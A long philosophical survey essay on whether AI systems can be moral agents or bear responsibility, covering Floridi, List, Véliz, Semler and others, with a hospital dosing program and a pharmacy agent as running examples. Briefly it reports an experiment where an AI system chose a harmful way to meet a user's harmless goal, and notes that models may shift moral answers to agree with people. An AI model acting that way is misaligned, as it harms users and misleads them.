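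Floridi admits that the rule may seem unfair. He replies that some misfortunes are tragic, and that otherwise people will have had fair warning. But a warning doesn't make blame deserved. If a teacher announces that the whole class will stay late if anyone talks, the quiet children have been warned, but they still aren't at fault when someone else talks. Floridi also says that he aims to prevent harm, not to blame anyone. This is a good reason to make people pay or change their methods, as strict liability does, and the proposal would be more convincing if it were limited to that.

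Instead, he writes that the agents who cause a result are morally answerable for it and open to praise or blame. He requires only that they can learn and change their behaviour, and he says that some artificial agents can. By this standard, the dosing program would be as responsible as the nurse, although he had written three years earlier that nobody scolds their iPhone apps. Telling everyone about the rule would also have no effect on the program, because only the people who build and run it could respond to the warning.

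### The comparison with companies

A company has no experiences of its own, yet people hold companies responsible all the time. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed to match the scale of the disaster. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper by the philosopher Christian List, used the case to argue that we sometimes have to blame the company itself, and that we might one day treat machines the same way.

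List doesn't infer that machines are responsible from the fact that this would close a gap. A hurricane does a great deal of damage for which no one is responsible, and it would be silly to blame the hurricane. In his view, something is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

- moral agency: it can judge what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements;
- knowledge: it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its options;
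- control: it has the control needed to choose between them.

According to List, a well-organised company can meet these conditions because it has procedures for deciding what is permissible and acting on the decision. People can challenge its actions and get reasons in reply. List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware couldn't support the same abilities, though he thinks existing machines fall short. The dosing program had a good deal of control, limited knowledge and no moral judgement.

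He therefore proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Money or insurance would have to back this responsibility. Someone would have to accept liability for the dosing program before the hospital connected it to a pump, so the family would know from the start whom to sue.

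This is a sensible rule, and it doesn't depend on whether machines can be moral agents. But List calls the arrangement a full transfer of responsibility, and only liability can be transferred in this way. An insurer can pay for a death without having done anything wrong. The half of the proposal about moral agents is riskier, because a regulator would need a reliable test of whether a machine makes moral judgements, and a manufacturer could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the result.

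Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, had drawn a similar comparison and argued that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of companies if they meet the conditions for giving companies rights. Laukyte's test for moral judgement is mostly behavioural. For example, if several people claim the same resource, a machine can show that it grasps fairness by distributing the resource according to need. A spreadsheet that ranks patients by need would do this too, so the test also needs something like List's requirement that we can challenge the answer.

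The obvious objection to the comparison is that companies are made of people, and a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do. When a critic writes to a ferry company to condemn its safety procedures, somebody reads the letter, sees that it is right and perhaps feels ashamed. List answers that the company's ability to respond is what matters, however it comes about. He accepts that a machine has no members to provide this ability and that engineers would have to produce it in some other way.

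Suppose the ferry company replaced its staff with software one by one, ending with its ethics committee, and went on answering complaints as well as before. On List's account it would be as responsible at the end as it was at the beginning. Someone who thinks that blame has to reach a mind would say that at some point there was nobody left to blame. The example of ordinary companies can't settle this, because it shows that a responsible thing need not be conscious as a whole, and leaves open whether it can do without conscious parts. (Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä avoid the problem by denying that either robots or groups are morally responsible.)

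### Do makers escape blame?

In 2017 a report for the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility. Christian List replies that treating a company as a legal person doesn't excuse its directors, and that people who operate, authorise or design a machine would also remain responsible for their part.

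List is right about the logic, but Johnson and Siponen feared that talk of responsible machines would affect how people think. Recent experiments give some indication of whether it does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports one in which all the participants read the same story about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal. The system chose a harmful way of achieving it, which led to financial losses. Participants judged the system more severely than the user on causality, blame, foreseeability and whether things would have gone differently without them. When asked to explain their answers, 20 per cent mentioned the system's autonomy and 6 per cent its capability.

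The user in this story asked for something innocent, so it isn't surprising that people judged him less harshly than the machine. The experiment can't show whether people blame a machine as they would a person, because it had no second version in which a human assistant chose the same harmful method.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compared teams of two people with teams of one person and an AI system. When things went badly, participants held a person more responsible when their teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. The person nearest the machine may therefore attract extra blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

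*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, summarises earlier work on manufacturers, which neither result above covers. In one experiment, based on publicised failures of AI, participants who read about a moral violation judged the system's action more wrong, but did not extend this judgement to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines and expected developers to pay more. So people may morally disapprove of a machine and still expect its maker to pay. None of these experiments tested whether calling a machine "accountable" changes anyone's verdict, so Siponen's fear remains plausible but unproven.

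### Which practices fit a machine

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that moral responsibility is flexible enough to include new kinds of technology. He drew on the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three ways people hold someone responsible. They may treat an action as showing what the person is like, ask for the reasons behind it, or respond with anger and sanctions.

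Some of this fits the dosing program better than the rest. Doctors could reasonably call the program reckless with elderly patients if it regularly gave them too much. They could also ask why it raised the dose, particularly if it had what Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka call an "ethical black box", a recorder like an aircraft's. But the recorder would show only what caused the dose, not a justification for it. Anger fits worst. According to Johnson, Thomas Hellström suggested in 2013 that robots could respond to praise and blame, which he compared to reinforcement learning. A program can learn from a signal that marks an outcome as bad, but the signal would work just as well if nobody was angry.

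Scientific publishing already makes this kind of distinction. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a paper. The same argument applies to newer AI agents that carry out much of a research project themselves. An agent may have found the result, but if the data turn out to be wrong, a human author has to explain the error and retract the paper. Authorship normally combines credit for the work with responsibility for it, and the rule keeps the two together by not listing the agent as an author. But a human author may then have to vouch for work she can't fully check.

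Legal personhood would do the opposite by giving the machine a formal position of its own. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. His warning doesn't refute List, who would give machines legal rights only if this served the interests of people and other beings that matter in themselves. But the danger is real, and much of it is financial. If the dosing program were a legal person with £10,000 and a court awarded the woman's family £1 million against it, the family would receive £10,000 unless the law also let them claim from the hospital or the manufacturer.

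## Since 2020: Whether an unconscious system could meet the ordinary conditions of moral agency

Floridi and Sanders counted some machines as moral agents by requiring less of a moral agent than most philosophers do, so anyone who kept the usual requirements could ignore their conclusion. Since 2020, the more interesting dispute has been whether a machine with no experiences could meet the usual requirements.

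### A proposal to drop the question

Behdadi and Munthe's *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020) reviewed the earlier debate and found it confused. Its two apparent sides, functionalists and defenders of the standard account, often mean different things by "moral agent". Functionalists require only the behaviour and reactions that defenders of the standard account treat as signs of rationality, freedom and consciousness. Some writers assume that only moral agents can be responsible, others that only responsible beings can be moral agents, and several have coined their own terms for kinds of agency, such as "virtual" and "surrogate" agency.

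Behdadi and Munthe also thought the debate overemphasized consciousness. Philosophers mostly required it for moral agency because they believed that other things, such as rational decisions, moral competence or responsibility, depended on it. One can understand all of these as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways, which need not involve any experience. A share-trading program, for example, arguably has practical rationality within its narrow field. Behdadi and Munthe allowed that some kinds of moral competence might still require experience.

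They therefore suggested that philosophers ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agents, such as assigning blame, instead of asking what a moral agent is. They compared this to how adults hold a child responsible for more as the child grows. How far a machine should take part would depend on the value of its task, the harm it might do and its effect on how people treat one another. In doubtful cases, they would rather mistakenly treat some machines as moral agents than mistakenly exclude any.

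Suppose the hospital holds a meeting after the overdose at which everyone involved explains what they did and what they will change, and someone proposes including the dosing program. The natural objection is that the program can't understand what was wrong with killing a patient. That objection is about the program's capacities, which brings back the old question. Behdadi and Munthe accept that arguments from the old debate can be used in the new one, but then they have moved the question more than replaced it. Their precaution also carries the familiar risk of overlooking the people behind the machine. Stenseke, in a thesis on moral machines, proposes a theory to bridge the approaches based on capacities and on practices.

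They end with what they call the demarcation problem, which any answer has to face. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of our moral practices may also exclude some people who belong in them, and loosening it to include all those people may let in some machines.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without feeling empathy or guilt. She argues that it could not be a moral agent, and that neither can algorithms, which resemble zombies in lacking sentience, the capacity for pleasure and pain.

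Véliz begins her argument with autonomy. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly had distinguished eight senses of the word, and Véliz finds most of them irrelevant to whether something is a moral agent. A tornado needs no human help, for example, but is not a moral agent. A person who copies other people's opinions lacks authenticity but can still do wrong. Only self-governance and responsiveness to reasons seem relevant, and she thinks nothing can govern itself in the moral sense unless it can respond to reasons.

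If a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping, Véliz argues, her aching arms only trigger an instruction. They aren't a reason for it to help, as they would be for a kind neighbour, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She also describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality US colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on payday loan ads. These algorithms can't resign or consider whether it is right to prey on such people.

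It isn't clear that existing algorithms fail to be moral agents because they lack sentience. The algorithm can't resign because its makers gave it one task and no way to assess that task, and adding a capacity for pain would not change that. Mice feel pain and can't assess their goals either. But a zombie behaves exactly like a person, so it could leave the college with every outward sign of disgust. The comparison with existing algorithms therefore gives little support to the argument, which has to apply to zombies.

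Véliz argues that a being that cannot feel cannot act for moral reasons. In her example, a zombie is standing on someone's foot. The person says that it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the person's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks people act well partly because they imagine what an action would do to others and may flinch at the thought. Here she follows Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. "Entities that do not feel cannot value," she writes, and she thinks acting for moral reasons requires having values of one's own. On her view, a machine's "values" would be items on a list with numerical weights.

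If Véliz is right, only a conscious being could work out ethical problems for itself, so James Moor's explicit ethical agents, which do this, would not be a separate category from his full ethical agents, which are also conscious. In support, she argues that machines can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it never to make people cry, but then it couldn't vaccinate children. The engineer can add an exception for vaccines, but will soon need another. Systems that follow written rules do have this weakness, but it comes from the rules, since a conscious clerk who never looked beyond the same list would make the same mistakes.

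Véliz rejects the suggestion that machines merely need more intelligence. She replies that psychopaths are often intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, yet feel no guilt and, in her view, are not full moral agents. But psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, so the example shows at best that moral agency requires moral emotions, and sentience matters only because those emotions depend on it. Véliz says this herself, and cites research that links callousness to a low sensitivity to pain.

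### Semler's four capacities

Véliz supervised Semler's doctoral thesis, which reaches the opposite conclusion about consciousness. In Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), engineers who can't make a robot conscious ask philosophers to help them build one that is a moral agent. The restriction applies only to phenomenal consciousness, because Semler thinks any moral agent needs access consciousness.

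Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", roughly something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Other philosophers had already argued that people can be responsible for acts whose reasons they weren't conscious of, and that companies are moral agents. But those people are conscious and companies have conscious members, while Semler's robot would contain no consciousness. She argues that it could still have each of four capacities.

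Like Johnson, Semler takes intentional action to require beliefs, desires and intentions, but she argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport for Zurich partly because of it, without any feeling attached to the belief. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling the desire. Some theories define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be something other than the desire. She takes intentions to be plans, which require reasoning about means and ends.

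Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, and a critic could say that their unfelt states count as beliefs and desires only for that reason. The critic would have to explain why consciousness makes this difference. Semler points out that the main theories define belief by what it represents, by the behaviour that reveals it or by its causes and effects, and none of these definitions includes experience.

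Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they don't yet have moral concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Having moral concepts also requires distinguishing moral rules from conventions. Most people can tell that hitting a colleague breaks a moral rule, while coming to work in pyjamas only breaks a convention.

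Pain is the hardest concept for the robot, and Semler grants that the robot would not know what pain feels like. But we also have a concept of pain that we apply to other people, and the robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave and that causing it is bad. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno had compared a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies colours, who could never grasp why a colour makes people happy or calm. Semler replies that the woman still has the concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people, and even how.

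**Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Suppose Aleks's quickest way home would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against going that way, and be able to change his route because of it. People often notice suffering by feeling for the sufferer, but a robot might recognise it from the sufferer's neural signs or from being told. Semler thinks a robot has acted for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that belief and desire.

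Véliz would say that the robot doesn't feel the pull of the reason. Semler answers that this feeling is common in people but not necessary for responding to reasons. We sometimes decide coolly, and sometimes we have to resist the stronger pull because it comes from fear or self-interest. If we learned that no feeling had influenced a woman's long series of good and flexible moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

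**Moral understanding.** Someone could obey a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding any of it. Semler takes her account of understanding from Alison Hills. On this account, a person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons and the reasons from the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require conscious experience.

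Some philosophers object that understanding requires empathy, in the sense of sharing another person's feelings as well as representing them. They cite psychopaths, who represent other people's feelings well but don't share them. Semler replies that psychopaths may instead be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble may come from their many failures of rational self-control.

### Motivation, and the charge of changing the subject

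Even an agent that understands morality may not care about it. Semler accepts that feelings help motivate people, who enjoy helping and dread guilt. But most philosophers reject the view that people act only for the sake of their own feelings, and Kant thought that the best actions don't depend on feelings. If some moral motives don't depend on how the agent will feel, a being without feelings might have them. Semler adds that her robot could want others to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

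Semler's reply depends on her claim that a desire need not feel like anything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without wanting the people in it to be comfortable, so to have a desire, the robot needs something that even a better thermostat would lack. Semler can say that the robot's desire is connected to beliefs, plans and moral concepts, none of which the thermostat has. That is a substantial difference, but Véliz would probably still deny that the robot cares.

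The other objection is that Semler has quietly weakened the idea of a moral agent. She replies that anyone who counts only conscious intentional actions has to explain what is special about them, and risks excluding the many things people do without conscious thought, such as braking for a pedestrian. She concedes that her argument won't persuade philosophers who think holding someone responsible is mainly a matter of emotions.

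The charge of weakening the idea of moral agency applies much more to Floridi and Sanders than to Semler, who calls accounts like theirs highly revisionary. They don't require mental states or responsibility, while she keeps both and drops only the requirement of conscious experience. The dosing program in the hospital case may be a moral agent on their account, but it isn't one on Semler's, because it had no concept of wrongness and could not have treated the woman's death as a reason against anything.

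Semler's thesis makes a distinction that resembles Floridi's. It separates deontic moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be held responsible for their actions. An action can therefore be wrong even if nobody is to blame for it. But even her deontic agents need moral capacities beyond adaptive behaviour, so bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic would not qualify.

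### What a robot could know about pain

Semler's argument is weakest on moral understanding. Véliz claims that a being needs at least some experience of pleasure and pain, not that it must have suffered every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt some pain. Semler answers with examples of people who understand what they have not lived through. Mel's ordinary sadness doesn't teach her what depression is like. People who have never been refugees can see why it matters that someone is one. We know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though we can't imagine being an octopus in pain.

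These examples show that moral understanding can go well beyond a person's own experience. But everyone in them has felt something, so they don't show whether a being that has never felt anything could have moral understanding. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is somewhat speculative.

Hills's list doesn't settle the matter either. If someone asked the robot why it is wrong to burn people, it could say that burns hurt, and it could draw the right conclusions about scalds and electric shocks. Véliz would ask whether the robot grasps what "hurt" means. The list includes only abilities to explain or infer, so a critic who thinks grasping pain takes more than these will say the list leaves it out.

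Semler also describes a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible. Véliz describes a zombie that steps off someone's foot when asked, and doubts that it responded to a reason. The two zombies are much the same, and people will probably judge them according to what they already thought about consciousness.

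Semler's best defence is that second-hand knowledge may be enough. A colour-blind train driver who can tell that a signal is red only by the position of its lamp is missing something about red, but he knows that he must stop, and we would blame him for driving on. The robot might likewise miss something about pain but know enough to be bound by the rule against causing it. People born unable to feel physical pain are some evidence for this, since they can learn that it is wrong to burn others. But they feel fear and grief, so Véliz could reply that they have all the acquaintance with suffering they need.

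The defence works if the robot only has to know what it must not do, but it is less convincing if the robot also has to see for itself why the rule is a good one. The driver can fully understand that he should stop to avoid a collision. But the most obvious reason pain is bad is how it feels, and an unconscious robot has never felt it. Semler has therefore made it plausible that an unconscious being could have moral obligations, though whether it could fully understand them remains open. She says her argument at least shifts the burden of proof, and that modest claim seems right.

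She also thinks that passing the test would not make her robot suitable for every role, since it would feel no anger at injustice and no pleasure in doing right. People who object to robot judges passing sentence have to explain why that decision should belong to someone who can feel, rather than just argue that a robot isn't a moral agent because it lacks consciousness. A defendant might reasonably want a judge who knows what it is like to dread prison, whatever the robot's other merits.

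### Design as covert manipulation

A robot with all four of Semler's capacities might still fall short of moral agency because someone else chose what it would want. Courtenage (2023) makes this argument in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* without relying on consciousness. Like List, he compares machines with companies, and he concludes that a machine's lack of conscious experience does not excuse it from responsibility. He requires a responsible agent to control its actions, intend them and know what harm they may cause, and machines seem able to meet these conditions much as companies do.

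Courtenage thinks the similarity breaks down over control. Suppose X wants Z to suffer and secretly blocks every option that would spare Z. If Y then harms Z because Y wants to, Y may still be to blame. But suppose X instead tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't even conceive of sparing Z. Y feels free and acts on Y's own beliefs and desires, but X put them there. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, and it normally excuses the person being controlled. Courtenage argues that every machine is in Y's position, because its design supplies its goals and its way of choosing between them.

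Companies are designed too, through their charters and policies. But a company's will depends partly on the wills of its members, which the charter didn't create. A board that comes to care about pollution can rewrite the company's aims. Courtenage holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, so this freedom keeps the company responsible. A machine has users and engineers, but it isn't made of them, and their freedom doesn't become part of its will. The ferry company in the earlier example would presumably stop being responsible once software had replaced all its staff.

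Courtenage considers two ways in which a machine might escape manipulation by its designers. It might choose at random, but its designers would have chosen that method for it, whereas people who let a die decide have chosen to use the die themselves. It might also rewrite its own program. Courtenage replies that it would judge the changes by standards that came from the original design, so it could never escape the manipulation.

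This last reply would also apply to people. A woman who rejects her parents' religion uses habits of thought she learned mostly from her parents and teachers, and nobody can assess their own upbringing independently of its influence. If that doesn't make her a victim of manipulation, a machine's inability to step outside its design isn't enough to make it one. Courtenage partly accepts this point when he allows that a design might be too weak to excuse the machine, though he doesn't say how weak it would have to be. His example is a robot that has only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and must learn from others how to do it.

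### Whether upbringing is like design

Sullins had already pointed out that people are products of their education and biology too. Powers compared a child's DNA to software and hardware, and the lessons of its upbringing to instructions from outside. Behdadi and Munthe accept this defence of machine agency.

In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) agrees with Semler that a moral agent need not be conscious, but requires one to be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. Artificial systems normally fail to be both at once. A machine that responds to moral reasons by deferring to human moral judgement, for example, isn't responsible for that judgement.

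The argument about design begins with a thought experiment by Alfred Mele about two philosophers. Ann loves hard work. Beth has other interests, until the dean has scientists secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now think alike and are equally content, but many people feel that only Ann is autonomous. If so, autonomy depends on how someone came to have her values. Mele's case of Ernie is closer to that of a machine, because Ernie, unlike Beth, had no earlier values to override. A being called Diana, who can predict the whole future, assembles Ernie's embryo so that he will do a certain thing thirty years later. In a modified version, she plans everything he will ever do.

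Philosophers disagree about Ernie. Harry Frankfurt held that what matters is what a person is like now, however he came to be that way. John Martin Fischer thinks that Beth's history undermines her responsibility, but that Ernie's does not, because his ways of reasoning are his own even though somebody arranged them. Gudmunsen thinks that both Beth and Ernie lack autonomy. To explain this, Gudmunsen proposes that people do not act autonomously if another agent's action is the causal source of their act. The causal source is, roughly, whatever is most strongly and reliably connected with the act across a range of circumstances. It doesn't matter whether the other agent intended the result.

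Ordinary people usually count as autonomous under this principle. Evolution gave human beings a taste for sugar and salt and a readiness to respond to danger, but evolution isn't an agent. Parents are agents, but their child already has dispositions that nobody chose. They may be the source of some of her habits, but they are seldom the source of most of what she does. Children whom a cult indoctrinates from birth are an exception. A typical machine is more like Ernie than like an ordinary person, because it has no evolved dispositions to counteract its designers' influence. Gudmunsen doesn't conclude that every designed system must lack autonomy, but thinks the most promising way to make a moral agent is to let one evolve in a computer.

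The principle explains what is disturbing about Diana, but it is less clear that it excludes machines that learn. The dosing program revised its rules based on earlier patients' results. If those results had been different, it might not have raised the woman's dose, whereas many different choices by the engineers might have led to the same dose. So the engineers may not be the causal source of the overdose. The program still wouldn't be responsible, because it couldn't respond to moral reasons, but that would have little to do with its having a designer.

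Evolved systems raise the opposite problem. Gudmunsen suggests that people designed dogs through selective breeding, though perhaps only as a borderline case of design. Researchers who keep the programs that behave morally and delete the rest seem to be doing much the same thing. If the researchers interfere less, the programs may be more autonomous, but there is less reason to expect them to become moral.

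Upbringing is therefore comparable to some kinds of design but not others. Good parents give a child reasons, answer her objections and expect her to disagree with them about something eventually. The hospital gave the dosing program a target it could not question. That is closer to what the cult does, although the cult's children may later meet someone who changes their minds. A machine that could reject some of what its engineers taught it would be more like the good parents' child. If we hold people responsible even when their parents left them much less room to think, it would be odd to excuse that machine.

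Behdadi and Munthe's demarcation problem applies here too. Suppose a middle-aged man learns that someone like Diana chose his embryo with his whole life in mind. He has always been able to listen to a complaint, see that it is justified and change what he does. His neighbours might pity him, but both they and he would probably still expect him to keep his promises.

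## Since 2023: Whether AI agents built from language models meet the criteria

Most of the machines in these arguments were simple, imaginary or both, whereas AI agents built from language models exist and can discuss the morality of what they do. A language model is a program that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. To make an agent, they add software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work on a task for hours or weeks. Calling the result an "agent" doesn't show that it is a moral agent. As Facal notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), computer scientists often use the word without implying subjectivity or full moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean more by it.

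### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), written a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi argued that language models do not think, reason or understand. In his view, they process the form of a text statistically, and this often gives the same result as a person grasping its meaning. It doesn't always, and he called ChatGPT's answer "kindly idiotic" when it was asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter (Laura). He still counted ChatGPT as a new kind of agent, one that acts without intelligence, because it had improved through reinforcement learning, whereas a wave on the sea changes things but can't learn to change them differently or better.

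The question about Laura is weak evidence now that AI agents have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Floridi can reply that he expected success, because he holds that success doesn't require intelligence. But then a model's results can't show whether it understands anything, and his denial that it does rests on the claim that it handles form without meaning. Stahl had made much the same claim about computers and data, and it is no easier to test now.

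Floridi treats this as a continuation of his earlier work. The 2023 article cites *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* for its idea of artificial agency, and he cites the two together in a later exchange published by Syndicate. He still holds that something can act without a mind. But in 2004 he and Sanders avoided the question of whether artificial agents have minds, and he now answers it. Moritz Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the announcement of one of his lectures, describes AI systems as acting without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. This position is bolder than the old one, because showing that a language model reasons would refute it but not the 2004 thesis.

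It is also unclear how ChatGPT could have separated agency from intelligence, since on the 2004 account a collection of matchboxes could be an agent, and the two were therefore already separate by 1961. Floridi may now mean something more demanding by "agency". He writes of the ability to act successfully, and success implies a goal, which he had deliberately left out of the original criteria. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out this omission, since people usually design artificial systems to achieve something, and adds a fourth condition to the original three.

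Floridi's *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026), the Spanish edition of a book he published in Italian in 2025, compares the term "AI" to "horsepower". People use "horsepower" without thinking of horses, and he expects that they will eventually stop looking for intelligence in AI. He says that the decision-maker may be an AI system, shaped by developers, users, other systems and its own learning. He suggests sharing responsibility among those involved and rethinking strict liability, as he did in 2016. He also says that the decisions that really matter are ultimately human ones, which fits poorly with his earlier hope of ending the search for a responsible human being. The 2023 article never calls ChatGPT a moral agent, but under the 2004 definition ChatGPT is one if it is an agent at all, because it can clearly do harm.

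Wong (2025) complains that Floridi, among many others, simply assumes that artificial systems can act. The complaint is fair of Floridi's short 2023 article, which cites another paper for the defence of this idea. The article's case therefore depends largely on whether a language-model agent meets the criteria in that paper.

### A pharmacy agent at three levels

Floridi doesn't go through the three criteria one by one in his article. The analysis below uses his method, but the example and conclusions are not his.

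Suppose the hospital pharmacy uses an agent built from a language model to keep blood thinners in stock. The agent reads the stock records, writes to suppliers and places orders. It keeps a file of notes and reads it before each new task. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text, were set during training and don't change while the pharmacy uses the agent.

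| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question and the reply | Yes | No | No |
| Several weeks of messages and orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weights, the notes and the software that runs the agent | Yes | Yes, if its timer is part of it | No |

A pharmacist asks an AI agent how many days' supply is left, and it tells her. It is interactive, because its reply depends on her question, but it does nothing until she asks. Floridi called MENACE autonomous because it was unpredictable, and one could say the same of the agent's wording. But that unpredictability depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a language model's choice of words. Porter (2024) notes in *Moral Agency in Silico* that a model with a temperature of zero always gives the same output for the same prompt. It would be odd for autonomy to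 depend on this setting. One reply also can't show that a system learns, so at the level of a single reply the system does not meet the criteria for agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks" with no autonomous agency.

An observer who follows the agent for several weeks sees it place orders for the pharmacy at night, when nobody has written to it. One supplier delivers late twice, and from then on the agent orders from that supplier a week earlier. The observer doesn't see the notes in the agent's stored memory that record the delays. At this level of abstraction, the agent meets all three criteria. It is also a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's definition, because a patient could die if the pharmacy ran out of a drug.

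*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) defines an agent as a system whose actions and goals always depend on its environment, a repertoire that adapts and a history it can access. The pharmacy's agent needs its notes to meet the history condition, since without them it would treat each late delivery as if it were the first.

But the three criteria miss what is most distinctive about agents built from language models. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), these agents generate courses of action that did not exist before someone gave them a goal. If every supplier ran out, for example, the pharmacy's agent might ask another hospital to lend some stock, though nobody had listed this as an option. The criteria put it in the same class as MENACE, the set of matchboxes that can only choose a square on a board. *Understanding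 Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) offers a more informative scheme, which compares systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, and by their abilities to affect the world directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons.

**Full access to weights and memory.** An engineer can read the notes, the weights and the instructions that tell the software when to start the model. Write *m* for the notes, *i* for whatever comes in and *W* for the weights. At each step the agent produces an output *o* and a new set of notes *m′*:

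(*o*, *m′*) = *F*<sub>*W*</sub>(*m*, *i*).

(If the temperature is above zero, *F*<sub>*W*</sub> gives only the probability of each result.) The notes change, as the beads in MENACE did, but the rule *F*<sub>*W*</sub> stays the same. The apparent new rule about a late supplier is a new sentence in a file. The system is therefore not adaptable at this level and, by Floridi's reasoning, not an agent.

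The result would be the same if the weights changed as the agent worked, because the engineer would then count them as part of the agent's state, like the beads.

The fixed weights do affect who is doing the learning. Floridi wrote in 2023 that language models keep learning, so their mistakes soon disappear. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, objected that ChatGPT does not improve in a self-directed way, because a firm with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitors and directs it. This objection is right about improvements from one version to the next, which are mostly the company's work. It is less convincing about the pharmacy's agent, which wrote its own note about the supplier. A nurse who could form no new memories but kept a careful notebook would also get better at her job, and nobody would credit her teachers for the improvement.

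### Can a language model deliberate about morality?

Porter argues that language models have a degree of moral agency. Porter draws on Floridi's philosophy of information, which Porter reads as treating agency as a spectrum, and on Dennett's view that a deterministic system can be free if it responds to reasons. Porter doesn't use the three criteria, but requires a model to weigh its options, keep its decisions in line with its values, revise them in light of new information, and notice and resolve conflicts between them. To test for these abilities, Porter gave models moral dilemmas at a temperature of zero, then added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The models adjusted their choices and corrected inconsistencies, and Porter concluded that they showed features of moral agency.

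This is a more relevant test than watching H and W on film, because it involves questioning the system. But a changed answer is poor evidence unless we know why it changed. Learning that the stranger on the track is a child may be a reason to reconsider, but the prospect of annoying one's friends usually isn't, and a model that changes its answer because of it may only be showing a tendency to agree with people. Porter says that the hypothesis would be false if the models' decisions never changed, but a person with firm principles might not change their decisions either.

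Porter also describes the conflict between a model's decisions as cognitive dissonance, which he defines as psychological discomfort. He says that models experience it, but in the same paper he says that they lack consciousness. The argument doesn't need the claim about discomfort and would be better without it. A larger problem is that dilemmas test a model's answers about a case, while an agent also has to act.

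Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that no amount of testing would help. The argument covers only those of Moor's explicit ethical agents that infer their principles from examples of human conduct. Passamonti supposes that such a machine must decide whether an action has a certain moral property and whether it is consistent with all the machine's earlier moral commitments. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti infers that nobody can guarantee that the machine will reach an answer, and gives the example of a military drone that might never decide between two actions. On Passamonti's view, a machine without this guarantee is not a moral agent.

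Turing's theorem doesn't support this. It rules out a single method for telling whether any given program will stop, but we can still prove that countless particular programs will. A language model's reply normally has a maximum length, so the model can't go on deliberating forever. The drone's engineers could also add a rule that it must hold its fire if it has no answer after ten seconds, which would still be a decision, even if it might be the wrong one.

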